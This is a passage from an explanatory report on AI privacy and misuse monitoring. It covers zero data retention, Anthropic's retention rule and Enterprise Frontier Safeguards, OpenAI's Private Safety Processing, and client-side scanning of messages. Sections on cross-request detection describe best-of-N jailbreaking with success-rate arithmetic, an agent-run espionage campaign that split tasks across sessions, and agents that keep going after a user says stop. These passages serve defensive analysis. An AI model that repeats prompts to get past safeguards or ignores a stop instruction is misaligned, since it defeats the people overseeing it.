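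OpenAI gave more detail that November in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). The newspaper, which was suing OpenAI, had demanded 20 million stored ChatGPT conversations. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that the company was developing features, including client-side encryption (encryption on the user's own device), that would help keep private conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". Automated systems would look for safety problems, and serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, plans to harm others or cybersecurity threats, might go to a small team of human reviewers.

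These promises conflict if OpenAI means them literally, because a conversation that a reviewer can read is accessible to OpenAI. Stuckey's statement doesn't explain how the company would reconcile them, but there are several ways it might try.

OpenAI could encrypt only the saved history. Its servers would still read each message to answer it, and classifiers would check it at the same time. OpenAI would keep anything dangerous for review and encrypt the rest with a key held on the user's device. This would protect old conversations from demands like the newspaper's, but OpenAI could still read every new message as it arrived.

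Alternatively, the whole conversation could take place inside a TEE that released it to reviewers only if a classifier found a serious threat. This would give most users nearly as much privacy as Incognito Chat, but OpenAI could promise only that nobody can read a conversation unless its software flags it. *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion. If the software wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of them, reviewers could open the conversations of 120,000 innocent people. Users would also need a way to check that OpenAI hadn't quietly broadened the classifier to cover less serious matters.

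A stricter system could send reviewers a warning without the conversation. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how OpenAI has been testing this with some business customers. OpenAI learns the category and severity of a problem, and the customer can investigate using its own records. With a private ChatGPT user, the suspect may be the only person who has the records. OpenAI could suspend the account, but a reviewer who knew only that a conversation was flagged as high-severity "violence" would have little basis for calling the police.

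Of these possibilities, the TEE that releases flagged conversations seems closest to what OpenAI described. It would be far more private than keeping every conversation in a form that staff can read, and it would preserve some chance of preventing an attack. But OpenAI would have to tell users that their conversations could be accessed in certain emergencies, because once its software flagged a conversation, it would no longer be true that "even OpenAI" could not read it.

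OpenAI had not brought such a system to ordinary users by the end of October 2026. The *ChatGPT release notes* for that month introduce locked chats, which a user opens with a four-digit PIN, but no encrypted ones. Resetting a forgotten PIN permanently deletes the locked chats, and support staff can't recover them. Tronco reports that the feature doesn't add end-to-end encryption or change how long OpenAI keeps the conversations. It mainly hides them from someone who borrows the user's device or sees their screen. In November, OpenAI said it was testing private inference, which could eventually provide that encryption.

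## Can patterns of misuse be found without the provider keeping the data?

Businesses could use AI privately well before Incognito Chat, through zero data retention (ZDR). The AI company's usual safety checks still run on each request, but the company then discards the prompt and the answer, so it can't compare a request with earlier ones. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each developed a way for software to look for patterns of misuse in records that the customer holds.

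### Why one request is not enough

Some attacks work by repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends a model hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past its safeguards.

Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 400 works is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%. Variations of the same prompt probably tend to fail together, which would lower the figure somewhat.

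The developer could respond by making the model harder to fool. If it cut the success rate from 0.5% to 0.05% per attempt, 400 attempts would still have an 18% chance of producing at least one success. Suspending the account after 50 similar prompts would give almost the same protection without changing the model, since 50 attempts at 0.5% have a 22% chance of at least one success. But the developer has to keep the failed attempts to notice that the prompts are similar, and under zero data retention (ZDR) it discards them.

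Counting also helps when the evidence is weaker. A classifier might flag 1% of an ordinary user's requests and 5% of an abuser's. If a million ordinary users and 100 abusers each send 400 requests, the ordinary users trigger about 4 million flags and the abusers about 2,000. Only about one flag in 2,000 comes from an abuser, so a single flag is nearly useless for identifying abusers. But an ordinary user averages about 4 flags and an abuser about 20. If the provider picked out everyone with 12 or more, it would find about 98 of the abusers along with some 850 ordinary users. Roughly one in ten people on that list would be an abuser, and human reviewers could work through it.

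Real users vary more than this. A bank's security testers ask about break-ins as part of their job and might collect more flags than most criminals, so a high count justifies little more than a closer look.

In this example, the provider doesn't need to keep any prompts and could store one number for each account instead. Anthropic already does something similar under its ZDR agreements, discarding a customer's inputs and outputs but retaining the results of its safety classifiers.

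Stored results are less useful when no single request looks suspicious. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Students and system administrators ask both questions every day. Together they might point to a cyberattack, but if each got a low score, adding the scores wouldn't reveal it, so the software has to compare what the person wrote.

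AI agents make it more pressing to find patterns across sessions, because they can divide a job among themselves. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation that Anthropic described in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. One agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A monitor that examined each session separately could easily have missed how the tasks fitted together. OpenAI says an agent can also misbehave when no person is misusing it, for example by carrying on after the user has told it to stop.

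Thieves can also steal a business customer's credentials and send requests in its name. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes such thefts as hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. The account belongs to a respectable company, so the sign of theft is a change in how that company uses the model.

Cross-request detection means looking for misuse in many requests taken together. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports the view of Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information. That seems right, so someone has to keep a record, and in 2026 the AI companies and their customers argued about who it should be.

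### What "zero" covers

The details of zero data retention (ZDR) differ between companies and between features of the same product. OpenAI offers approved API customers two options, Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR. Both leave prompts and answers out of its abuse logs. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, customers can still use features that store data. ZDR also switches off the setting that saves a model's responses. Some features, such as stored conversations and custom model training, don't qualify for ZDR because they need saved data.

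Even under ZDR, OpenAI may keep some data for up to 24 hours. When many requests begin with the same long text, its servers can save the model's intermediate work on that text, in encrypted form, and reuse it. This data is kept too briefly to be much use for detecting misuse.

Anthropic also offers zero data retention (ZDR) for Claude Code, its programming agent, except where it needs to store data to comply with the law or combat misuse. Mistral offers ZDR only for requests that don't depend on stored history, according to the company's *Zero data retention*. OpenAI has never applied ZDR to ChatGPT's consumer plans, including the paid ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

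In return for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI makes customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules. For instance, a company that builds a medical chatbot on OpenAI's model has to watch for misuse by the chatbot's users, since OpenAI has kept no conversations to check.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Only approved partners could use Mythos. Fable, which was generally available, uses the same underlying model with extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic required customers to accept 30-day retention of every prompt and answer, even if they used the models through another company's cloud. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the data stayed with Amazon or Google.

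The rule affected businesses with ZDR agreements, which had to switch retention on before they could use the new models. They could keep ZDR if they stayed with older models. The rule changed nothing for people on Anthropic's consumer plans, whose chats the company already stored.

By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. If the company's software flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law required it to keep them. Under its general policy, it could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

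Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret questions, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have had a copy of the questions. The foundation was concerned about leaks, not personal privacy. A leak would make the test worthless, however carefully Anthropic had guarded the questions.

Anthropic later described what it had heard from customers in regulated industries. A bank or hospital that gives another company sensitive data to store has to notify its own customers and update its contracts. It may also have to follow strict rules about who can see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. Customers accepted that a person should check what the software flags, but many needed that person to be one of their own employees, already trained and cleared for the work.

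In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that its 30-day retention rule posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt it too. The company still considered retention for 30 days "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

### OpenAI's answer, and Anthropic's change of course

On 19 August, about a week after the risk report, OpenAI said it would continue to offer zero data retention on its frontier models and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests. It also said that some recent models had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, and that many organisations could not accept this. The description fits Anthropic, though OpenAI named no company.

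Anthropic and OpenAI agreed about the danger. OpenAI wrote that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions, for example when people repeatedly probe a model's safeguards or disguise a threat as routine research. Gogia thought the companies disagreed mainly about how much raw content to keep besides the warning signals. In his view, Anthropic wanted to keep enough to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to keep only the alert and leave the investigation to the customer.

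Anthropic soon moved towards the same position. On 1 September, along with Fable 5.1, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers could store the 30 days of records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic said it had developed the system with more than 100 customers, so the work must have begun before OpenAI's announcement two weeks earlier, though competition may have sped it up.

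Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes Anthropic as backing away from its requirement after customers pushed back. The Stack emphasises that customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. Both descriptions are fair, because Anthropic no longer insists on holding the records itself but still requires that its software be able to search them.

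The new system was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ordinary ZDR in the meantime. This was a bigger concession than Enterprise Frontier Safeguards itself, because nobody had to keep these customers' prompts, which Anthropic had called essential a few weeks before. The risk was probably modest, since Anthropic chose which organisations were eligible and generally limited them to internal business use. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that real-time classifiers still check all of these customers' traffic and that Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. But an approved company's employees can misuse a model, and thieves can steal the company's credentials.

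Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). Customers can use it through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's cloud or Google's, and support for Microsoft's is due later.

### What applies now

As of late November 2026, a business's data could fall under any of nine arrangements, depending on which company's model the business used and what the two had agreed. The table leaves out legal exceptions and the handling of suspected images of child sexual abuse.

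| Arrangement | Who gets it | Who stores prompts and answers | Can the AI company's staff read them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's most capable models, by default | Any business customer | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on their clouds, for at least 30 days | Approved reviewers can, if software flags them |
| The same models with temporary ZDR | Eligible customers | Nobody | No |
| The same models with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Eligible customers in the beta | The customer | No |
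| Anthropic's other models with ZDR | Approved customers | Nobody, unless needed to combat misuse | Not normally |
| OpenAI's API, by default | Any API customer | OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | Yes |
| OpenAI with ZDR | Approved customers | Nobody | No |
| OpenAI with ZDR and Private Safety Processing | Approved customers that set up their own storage | The customer | No |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | Customers OpenAI has notified in writing | OpenAI, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
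| OpenAI's Safety Retention | Customers OpenAI has notified in writing | OpenAI, if a classifier flags them | Yes |

Sources differ slightly on how long a customer must keep its records under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The Stack reported in September that customers would apply their own retention policies. When the rollout began, Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) gave the period as 30 days. The two accounts would be consistent if 30 days is a minimum.

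OpenAI's commitment to ZDR is weaker than its August announcement suggests, as the last two rows show. In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for specific customers if it tells them in writing beforehand. It then stores those customers' content under Private Retention, which keeps the content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's own systems and excludes it from human review. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated checks. A sample might be enough to count flags, but it could easily omit one of the two innocent-looking questions in Houze's example.

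Under Safety Retention, OpenAI's staff can read what the classifiers flag. OpenAI says it will impose Safety Retention only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". So both OpenAI and Anthropic can still require data to be stored. Anthropic applies its rule to everyone by default and grants exceptions, while OpenAI grants ZDR to approved customers and can withdraw it from particular ones.

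### How the two designs compare

In both Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, software reads a customer's recent prompts and answers together and raises an alert if it finds a worrying pattern. The customer's own staff then investigate.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data lies | With the customer, or encrypted on OpenAI's systems | In the customer's own cloud account |
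| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses to |
| Who runs the detection | OpenAI | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on services they manage |
| What the AI company learns | The category and severity of an alert | What the customer reports back |
| Who reviews a flag | The customer | The customer |
| If the customer is the abuser | OpenAI can act on the alert | The alert goes to the abuser |
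| Linking different customers | Not explained in the announcement | Not explained in the announcement |

In Anthropic's version, customers can store the data themselves, hold the encryption keys, have only software review the data, or choose any combination of the three. Anthropic doesn't charge for these options, but customers pay their cloud provider to store the data and move it in and out.

Anthropic's software looks for serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. When it detects a threat, it creates a Safety Case, which Pogorelec reports contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect the case from their cloud storage or feed it into the system they already use for security alerts. They then look up the flagged conversations in their own records.

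Wells Fargo, one of the banks that worked on the design, said in Anthropic's announcement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." On Amazon Bedrock and services that Google manages, the cloud company runs the detection instead and the data never leaves its systems, so alerts reach the customer without Anthropic handling the conversation.

Even when customers hold the encryption keys, the AI company's software can still read their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that the company's employees may be unable to see the data while its systems can, because a program has to decrypt a conversation before checking it. Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you". Customers therefore have to trust a program written by the company they don't want reading their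 records.

This monitoring is less alarming than it may sound, because customers who use a hosted model already trust the provider's software with readable text. The model has to read every prompt to answer it. The monitoring adds a second program that reads the text and a copy that is kept for weeks. An attacker who broke into the storage could take a month of conversations at once, whereas under ordinary ZDR there would be almost nothing to take.

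OpenAI might be able to prove what its monitoring software does. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the team working on private infrastructure at OpenAI, discusses encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation. A bank could use these techniques, as phones do with WhatsApp's Private Processing, to check that a monitor sends out only a category and a severity, not the conversation.

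Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are difficult because OpenAI would want to change the monitor whenever it learned of a new kind of attack, perhaps within hours, but a bank might want to examine each version before letting it process a month of confidential records. If the bank's review takes a week, the old monitor may miss the new attack during that time.

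### Who investigates a flag

Having the customer investigate makes it easier to distinguish misuse from legitimate work. A provider that sees dozens of questions about breaking into a bank's network can't easily tell whether they come from a thief or the bank's own security testers, but the bank's staff can find out with a phone call. The staff may also be the only people legally allowed to read the conversations.

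It also gives the customer more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that security teams must now staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank already has people who handle security alerts at night and on weekends, but a small firm might not open a Safety Case until Monday. Gogia similarly said that ZDR moves the burden of gathering evidence to the customer.

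The value of alerting the customer directly depends on who is misusing the model. If a thief has stolen the customer's credentials, the customer is a victim and has good reason to act quickly. A dishonest employee is usually as much the employer's problem as Anthropic's. In both cases, the customer may well respond faster than a reviewer at an AI company would.

A customer might be less eager to investigate misuse that hurts only outsiders, particularly if a senior employee is responsible or an admission could lead to a lawsuit. Abdullahi writes that the customer's team reports back to Anthropic after reviewing flagged transcripts. Anthropic would then learn the result from the organisation with the most to lose by reporting it. In its September announcement, Anthropic did not explain what it would do if a customer ignored a case or reported it as a false alarm.

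The design is weakest if the organisation itself intends the misuse, because the alert then goes to the people it is about, who also control the records that would prove what they did. Anthropic would still have its real-time classifiers, but these check each request separately, which is the limitation that cross-request detection was meant to address.

OpenAI is in a somewhat better position because it receives its own signal. It can use the category and severity to decide whether to restrict the account, even if the customer does nothing. OpenAI lets customers appeal and share relevant records to show that their activity was legitimate. An honest customer could usually clear up a mistake this way, but would have to reveal some of the data it wanted to keep private. A customer might refuse to share anything because it has something to hide, or because it is a law firm that cannot share its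 clients' documents.

The main defence against malicious customers is that both companies require approval for these arrangements. A criminal group would find it harder to pass as an established bank than to open an ordinary account. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025, for example, apparently misused ordinary Claude accounts, whose records Anthropic held. Among approved customers, stolen credentials and dishonest employees are probably a greater danger than a malicious customer, and customer-run investigation handles those threats best. The balance of risks could change if the companies extended eligibility from large, regulated firms to much smaller ones.

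### Misuse spread across customers

The new designs may have a bigger weakness, because a count kept separately for each account is much less effective when one group works through several accounts. Both companies acknowledge this. OpenAI mentions people who coordinate across accounts, and Anthropic wants to compare data "across time and accounts".

A large company may have thousands of accounts under one agreement, and software that searches the company's records can compare all of those accounts. Comparing different customers' accounts is harder because each customer's records are kept in its own storage and encrypted with its own keys. Customers may also object. A bank, for example, is unlikely to let its prompts be compared with a rival's.

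An AI company that holds all its customers' records can search them together. Under the June rule, Anthropic could do this for customers whose data it stored itself, but data on Amazon's and Google's clouds stayed with those companies. Tracing the 2025 espionage operation from account to account would have been harder if the records had been split among customers who could each see only their own.

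OpenAI can at least compare alerts. If five customers triggered severe alerts of the same kind in the same week, it would have a reason to look further. But it couldn't tell from the category and severity alone whether one group was behind all five or whether five security teams had read about the same new flaw. The companies could partly solve this by letting the software share more detail between customers, such as a fingerprint of a malicious file. Customers would then reasonably want to know exactly what was leaving their systems.

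The strongest argument for Anthropic's original rule is that the most dangerous campaigns may use many customers' accounts, and only the provider can see the whole of such a campaign. The strength of this argument depends on how common these campaigns are, and neither company has published figures that would show this. When misuse involves a single customer, as it does with most insiders and many stolen credentials, Anthropic loses little by leaving the records where they are.

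### When the AI company still keeps something

OpenAI makes an exception in every arrangement, including Private Retention, for suspected images of child sexual abuse, which it keeps for a person to check. Without this evidence, the reports the law requires would be of little use to the police, as Amazon's reports were.

Most customers lose very little privacy through the exception. A bank's employees, for example, have no legitimate reason to upload such an image. A hospital doctor documenting a child's injuries might have one, and human review protects that doctor from an automatic report. OpenAI describes the exception only for images and files. Extending it to written conversations would be much harder, because the same words are commonly used for both innocent and criminal purposes.

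Safety Retention covers other severe risks, but OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing before it starts keeping flagged content, and it can't recover requests it has already discarded. The notice is fair to an honest company with a dishonest employee, and it gives the company a chance to help. But if the company itself is under suspicion, it learns from the notice that OpenAI is about to start keeping its flagged content.

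Outsiders can't yet judge how well either system works. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted in early September that neither company had published an independent audit or its criteria for what counted as unsafe. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for that month, and its developer documentation now cites one. A description of the design is useful, but the mistakes that auditors found in WhatsApp's Private Processing show why an audit matters too. An audit of these systems would also need to measure how many real attacks the software missed and how many innocent customers it flagged.

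The law is unsettled too. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said that zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. Customers who join the new systems will have a copy on their own servers, and neither company has addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain it. People suing the customer could presumably request it like any other business record, so a law firm that avoided Anthropic's storage in June might now have to decide what to do with a month of data on its own servers.

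## Could phones check messages before they are encrypted?

Because an encrypted messenger's servers hold only ciphertext, any automatic check of a private chat has to happen on a phone. In client-side scanning, the phone checks a message or photo before the app encrypts it or after the app decrypts it. The phone might then warn its owner, block the message or report it.

### Known images and new content

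*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways of checking messages before they are encrypted. Its fourteen authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two pioneers of public-key encryption.

The first method, perceptual hashing, looks for copies of known pictures. A program turns each picture into a short fingerprint that stays the same, or nearly the same, when someone resizes the picture or saves it in another format. The phone compares this fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known pictures. For child sexual abuse images, the lists come from organisations legally allowed to keep them, such as NCMEC in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain, so a company can search for the images without possessing them. NCMEC alone has shared more than nine million fingerprints, according to *Chat control proposes one law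 for two problems* (Wilde, 2026).

The second method uses a classifier, which can also detect content that nobody has catalogued. Abelson and colleagues consider this the best way to check video and, usually, text.

Both methods are harder on a phone than on a server. A phone has less computing power, and anyone who owns one can study the program on it. A phone also can't compare messages across millions of accounts, as email spam filters do.

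### Apple's plan

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known child abuse images while uploading them to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. The plan did not cover messages or photographs that stayed on the phone. Apple (2021) described the system in a technical review:

1. Apple would build its list only from fingerprints that child safety organisations under at least two different governments had each submitted. This was meant to stop any one government from adding other pictures.
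2. The phone would compute each photograph's fingerprint with a program called NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted copy of the list. The cryptography would hide the result even from the phone.
3. The phone would upload the photograph with a sealed "safety voucher" containing the result.
4. Apple's servers could open the vouchers of matching photographs only once an account had passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches.
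5. An Apple employee would then look at low-resolution copies. If they showed child abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

The threshold of 30 matches was meant to keep accidental matches from exposing anyone. When Apple compared 100 million innocent photographs with NCMEC's list, it got three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million and aimed for less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of wrongly flagging any given account. If errors are independent, someone with five million photographs would have about five false matches on average, and the chance of reaching 30 would be roughly three in 100 trillion, well within Apple's target. But errors are not always independent. A parent might take 30 nearly identical pictures of a child in the bath, and whatever made one of them match could make the rest match too. The human reviewer was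 meant to catch such cases.

The arithmetic also leaves out matches that people cause on purpose. Outsiders soon extracted an early version of NeuralHash from Apple's software, and within 48 hours of its publication others had made images with matching fingerprints. An attacker could try to incriminate someone by sending them harmless-looking pictures that matched the list. Apple planned a second, secret fingerprint check on its servers before the human review, which would have made this much harder.

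Apple paused the plan in September 2021, a month before *Bugs in our Pockets* appeared, and abandoned it in December 2022 (IAPP, *Apple to expand encryption in its cloud backups, halts CSAM rollout*). In August 2023, Sarah Gardner, who runs the Heat Initiative, a child safety campaign, asked Apple to revive it. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy, replied that the company could not build such a system without endangering its users' security and privacy (Apple, 2023). Apple had said in 2021 that its design would not require users to trust the company. Neuenschwander now repeated one of the critics' main questions, asking how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured a scanning tool to look for political activity.

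### The case for checking known images

Gardner argued that detecting images of child abuse protects the privacy of the people in them. Someone who was abused as a child may know that strangers are still exchanging pictures of the abuse, but has no say in how private those strangers' chats are. She believed Apple's plan could have removed millions of images and videos from iCloud. Checks on phones might also recover some of the reports Meta lost by encrypting Messenger.

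The technology works best for known images of child sexual abuse, because someone has already confirmed that each picture on the list is illegal and the program doesn't have to guess what anyone intended. IWF's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* advocates "upload prevention", which stops people from sharing these images. An app could block a matching picture without reporting the user to the police or anyone else. This wouldn't identify offenders, but it would reduce the circulation of the images, and a mistaken match would only stop one photograph from being sent.

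Opponents doubt that the matching is reliable enough. In September 2025, nearly 500 researchers from 34 countries signed an open letter against a European scanning proposal, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. Patrick Breyer's *'Danger to Democracy'*, a campaigner's account of the letter, quotes its warning of "unacceptably high false positive and false negative rates". The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* answers a similar warning by arguing that critics predicted the same of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's fingerprinting program, and that the "false positive apocalypse" did not happen.

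That is a good reply about known images, but newer research complicates it. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, found that NeuralHash gave some pictures of different faces the same fingerprint, far more readily than its design would suggest. NeuralHash also often failed to recognise pictures that should have matched, and the paper found near-matches in PhotoDNA too. However, it looked for matches between any two faces in a collection. Apple's test compared ordinary photographs with the real list, so it is a better guide to how often an innocent user would be flagged by accident. Outsiders can't repeat that test because, as Wilde notes, independent researchers have no access to the real database and have to use substitutes.

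*Double Down on Defense*, a paper from August 2026, presents a way to make some perceptual hashes more resistant to tampering without retraining them. But *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends that people verify matches when the stakes are high, because two different pictures can have the same hash.

Even a correct match can point to the wrong person. Wilde reports that in 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because hijackers had used other people's social media accounts to post abuse material. The software had identified the material correctly, but a prosecutor still had to read every file to find out that the account's owner was innocent.

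The second objection is that a system built for one kind of content can be extended to others. Possessing the pictures on the list is a crime, so outsiders can't inspect them and can't easily tell whether somebody has added a photograph of a protest. Apple's requirement of two governments would have helped, but Abelson and colleagues ask what would happen if Russia and Belarus submitted the same fingerprints. Apple said it would refuse to look for any other kind of content. MacRumors' *University Researchers Who Built a CSAM Scanning System* (2021) quotes two researchers, Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha, who had built a similar system and found its potential uses disturbing. They pointed out that the Chinese app WeChat already matches content to find dissident material.

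WeChat's example shows that governments can also misuse scanning on servers. Scanning on the phone is more dangerous because a phone also holds notes and photographs that its owner has never sent. Abelson and colleagues argue that a small change to the software could extend the scan to all of them.

They also worry about security. From 2009, China required new computers to include a program called Green Dam, which it advertised as a pornography filter. The program also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. It was so badly written that any website a user visited could take over the computer. A scanner confined to one app would have less access than Green Dam did, but one built into the operating system could reach everything on the phone. The lists of fingerprints could also expose victims. A researcher who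 studied PhotoDNA found that its fingerprints can be turned back into tiny grey pictures, some clear enough to identify a person.

These objections are strongest against a system that reports people. An app that only stopped users from sending known images would avoid false accusations, but users would still have to trust whoever maintains the secret list of images.

### Why AI misuse is harder to recognise

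A list of known images can't include a picture that an AI model has just made. Once somebody catalogues the picture, phones can recognise copies of it, but the person who made it can easily make another. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) explains that newly generated abuse images can also delay other urgent cases, because police have to work out whether a realistic picture shows an actual child who needs help.

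Perceptual hashing is more useful after a victim has found a fake nude of herself. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in the journal version of their paper that blocking identified intimate images could reduce the harm to victims, because people often download and reshare them. Blocking would not stop someone from sharing the picture the first time.

Text is even harder to check because its meaning often depends on who is writing to whom. "Please send the £400 to this new account" could come from a landlord or a fraudster. A penetration tester and a criminal hacker might send the same code, and a question about growing bacteria could come from a student. Abelson and colleagues report that Europol, the EU's police agency, used a list of about 5,000 words, including slang, to find messages about drugs and guns. They expect that such a list on everyone's phone would flag hunters,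 gun collectors and novelists. The software might also treat speakers of some languages unfairly. If its makers had collected Albanian drug slang but very little ordinary Albanian, Albanian speakers could trigger more false alarms than other people.

A modern language model would do better than a word list, and on a phone it could read the whole conversation. But the conversation may not contain the fact that matters, such as whether a company has hired the person probing its network. In a later open letter to the EU, researchers made a similar point about context and objected to extending voluntary scanning to text, video and newly made abuse material, according to heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts*.

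It is also hard to measure how well a classifier works on new material. Researchers can train it on older images and test it on ones that investigators found later, and reviewers can count how many flags are wrong. Wilde therefore goes a little too far when she argues that the error rate on unidentified material can't be established even in principle because, unlike with known images, there is no answer sheet to mark against. But the number of harmful messages a classifier misses is much harder to learn, especially in encrypted chats, where nobody can sample the unflagged messages.

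Existing results are discouraging. The German prosecutors' office tested experimental classifiers on material that police had seized from suspects. The classifiers wrongly flagged 5 to 7% of the innocent material, including pictures of flowers. The researchers had set them to miss as little as possible, which makes sense for a suspect's hard drive. A messenger would presumably choose a setting that flags less innocent material but misses more of what it is meant to find.

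### A hundred million false alarms a day

Even a very accurate classifier would make many mistakes because people send so many messages. As an illustration, suppose a messenger carries 100 billion messages a day and one in a million is harmful. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
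|---|---|---|
| Sent each day | 100,000 | About 100 billion |
| Flagged | 90,000 | About 100 million |
| Not flagged | 10,000 | About 99.9 billion |

Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, the company would need more than 100,000 reviewers working eight hours a day. Abelson and colleagues put Facebook's total number of human moderators at 15,000 around 2020. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless message in a million, about a thousandth of the rate in the example.

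The Canadian Centre's reply is persuasive for known images, however. If all 100 billion messages were photographs and phones made errors at the rate Apple measured, there would be about 3,000 false matches a day. A company could check those by hand, and a threshold like Apple's would remove nearly all of them.

A second classifier could reduce false alarms by rechecking flagged messages. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave 81,000 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. But both may well flag the same joke by mistake. And if the second classifier were too large to run on a phone, phones would have to send it 100 million private messages a day, nearly all of them innocent.

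### Warning the user or reporting them

The harm from a false alarm depends on who receives it. Suppose someone gets ten messages a day from strangers, and her phone uses the classifier from the example to warn her about suspicious ones. She would see a false warning about once every 100 days and could ignore it. If the phone reported suspicious messages to the police instead, the same mistake could lead to an investigation.

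| What the phone does | Who learns of a flag | Cost of a false flag | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the user | The user | A brief interruption | WhatsApp's Scam Alert |
| Refuses to send the content | The user | An innocent message isn't sent | A block on known abuse images |
| Tells a parent | The child and the parent | The child loses some privacy | Part of Apple's 2021 plan |
| Reports to the company or the state | Reviewers, and perhaps the police | Strangers see private content, and the user may come under suspicion | Apple's photo plan; Green Dam |

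A private warning is also more compatible with end-to-end encryption than a report, because only the report reveals something about the message to an outsider. But a warning only helps if the person who sees it wants to avoid the harm, as the target of a scam probably does. Two people planning a fraud together would dismiss the warning or never turn the feature on. A warning also doesn't help the victim of a fake nude if the sender and the recipient both want to share it.

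Apple kept a warning feature called Communication Safety after abandoning its photo-scanning plan. It uses a classifier on the phone to look for nudity in pictures and videos that children send or receive, and by 2023 it was on by default for child accounts. Apple also offers adults a Sensitive Content Warning for unwanted nude images. Both features work without giving Apple access to the pictures and without determining whether AI made them.

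Apple originally planned for its feature for children to let parents of children under 13 receive a notification if a child went ahead after two warnings. Abelson and colleagues feared that these alerts could reveal that a child was gay before the child was ready to tell their parents. The version Apple kept warns only the child, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's plan to scan iPhone photos for child abuse material is dead*.

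Scam Detection in Google's Messages and Phone apps also runs on the phone, according to Diablo Tech Blog's *WhatsApp's new Scam Alert feature* (2026).

### WhatsApp's Scam Alert

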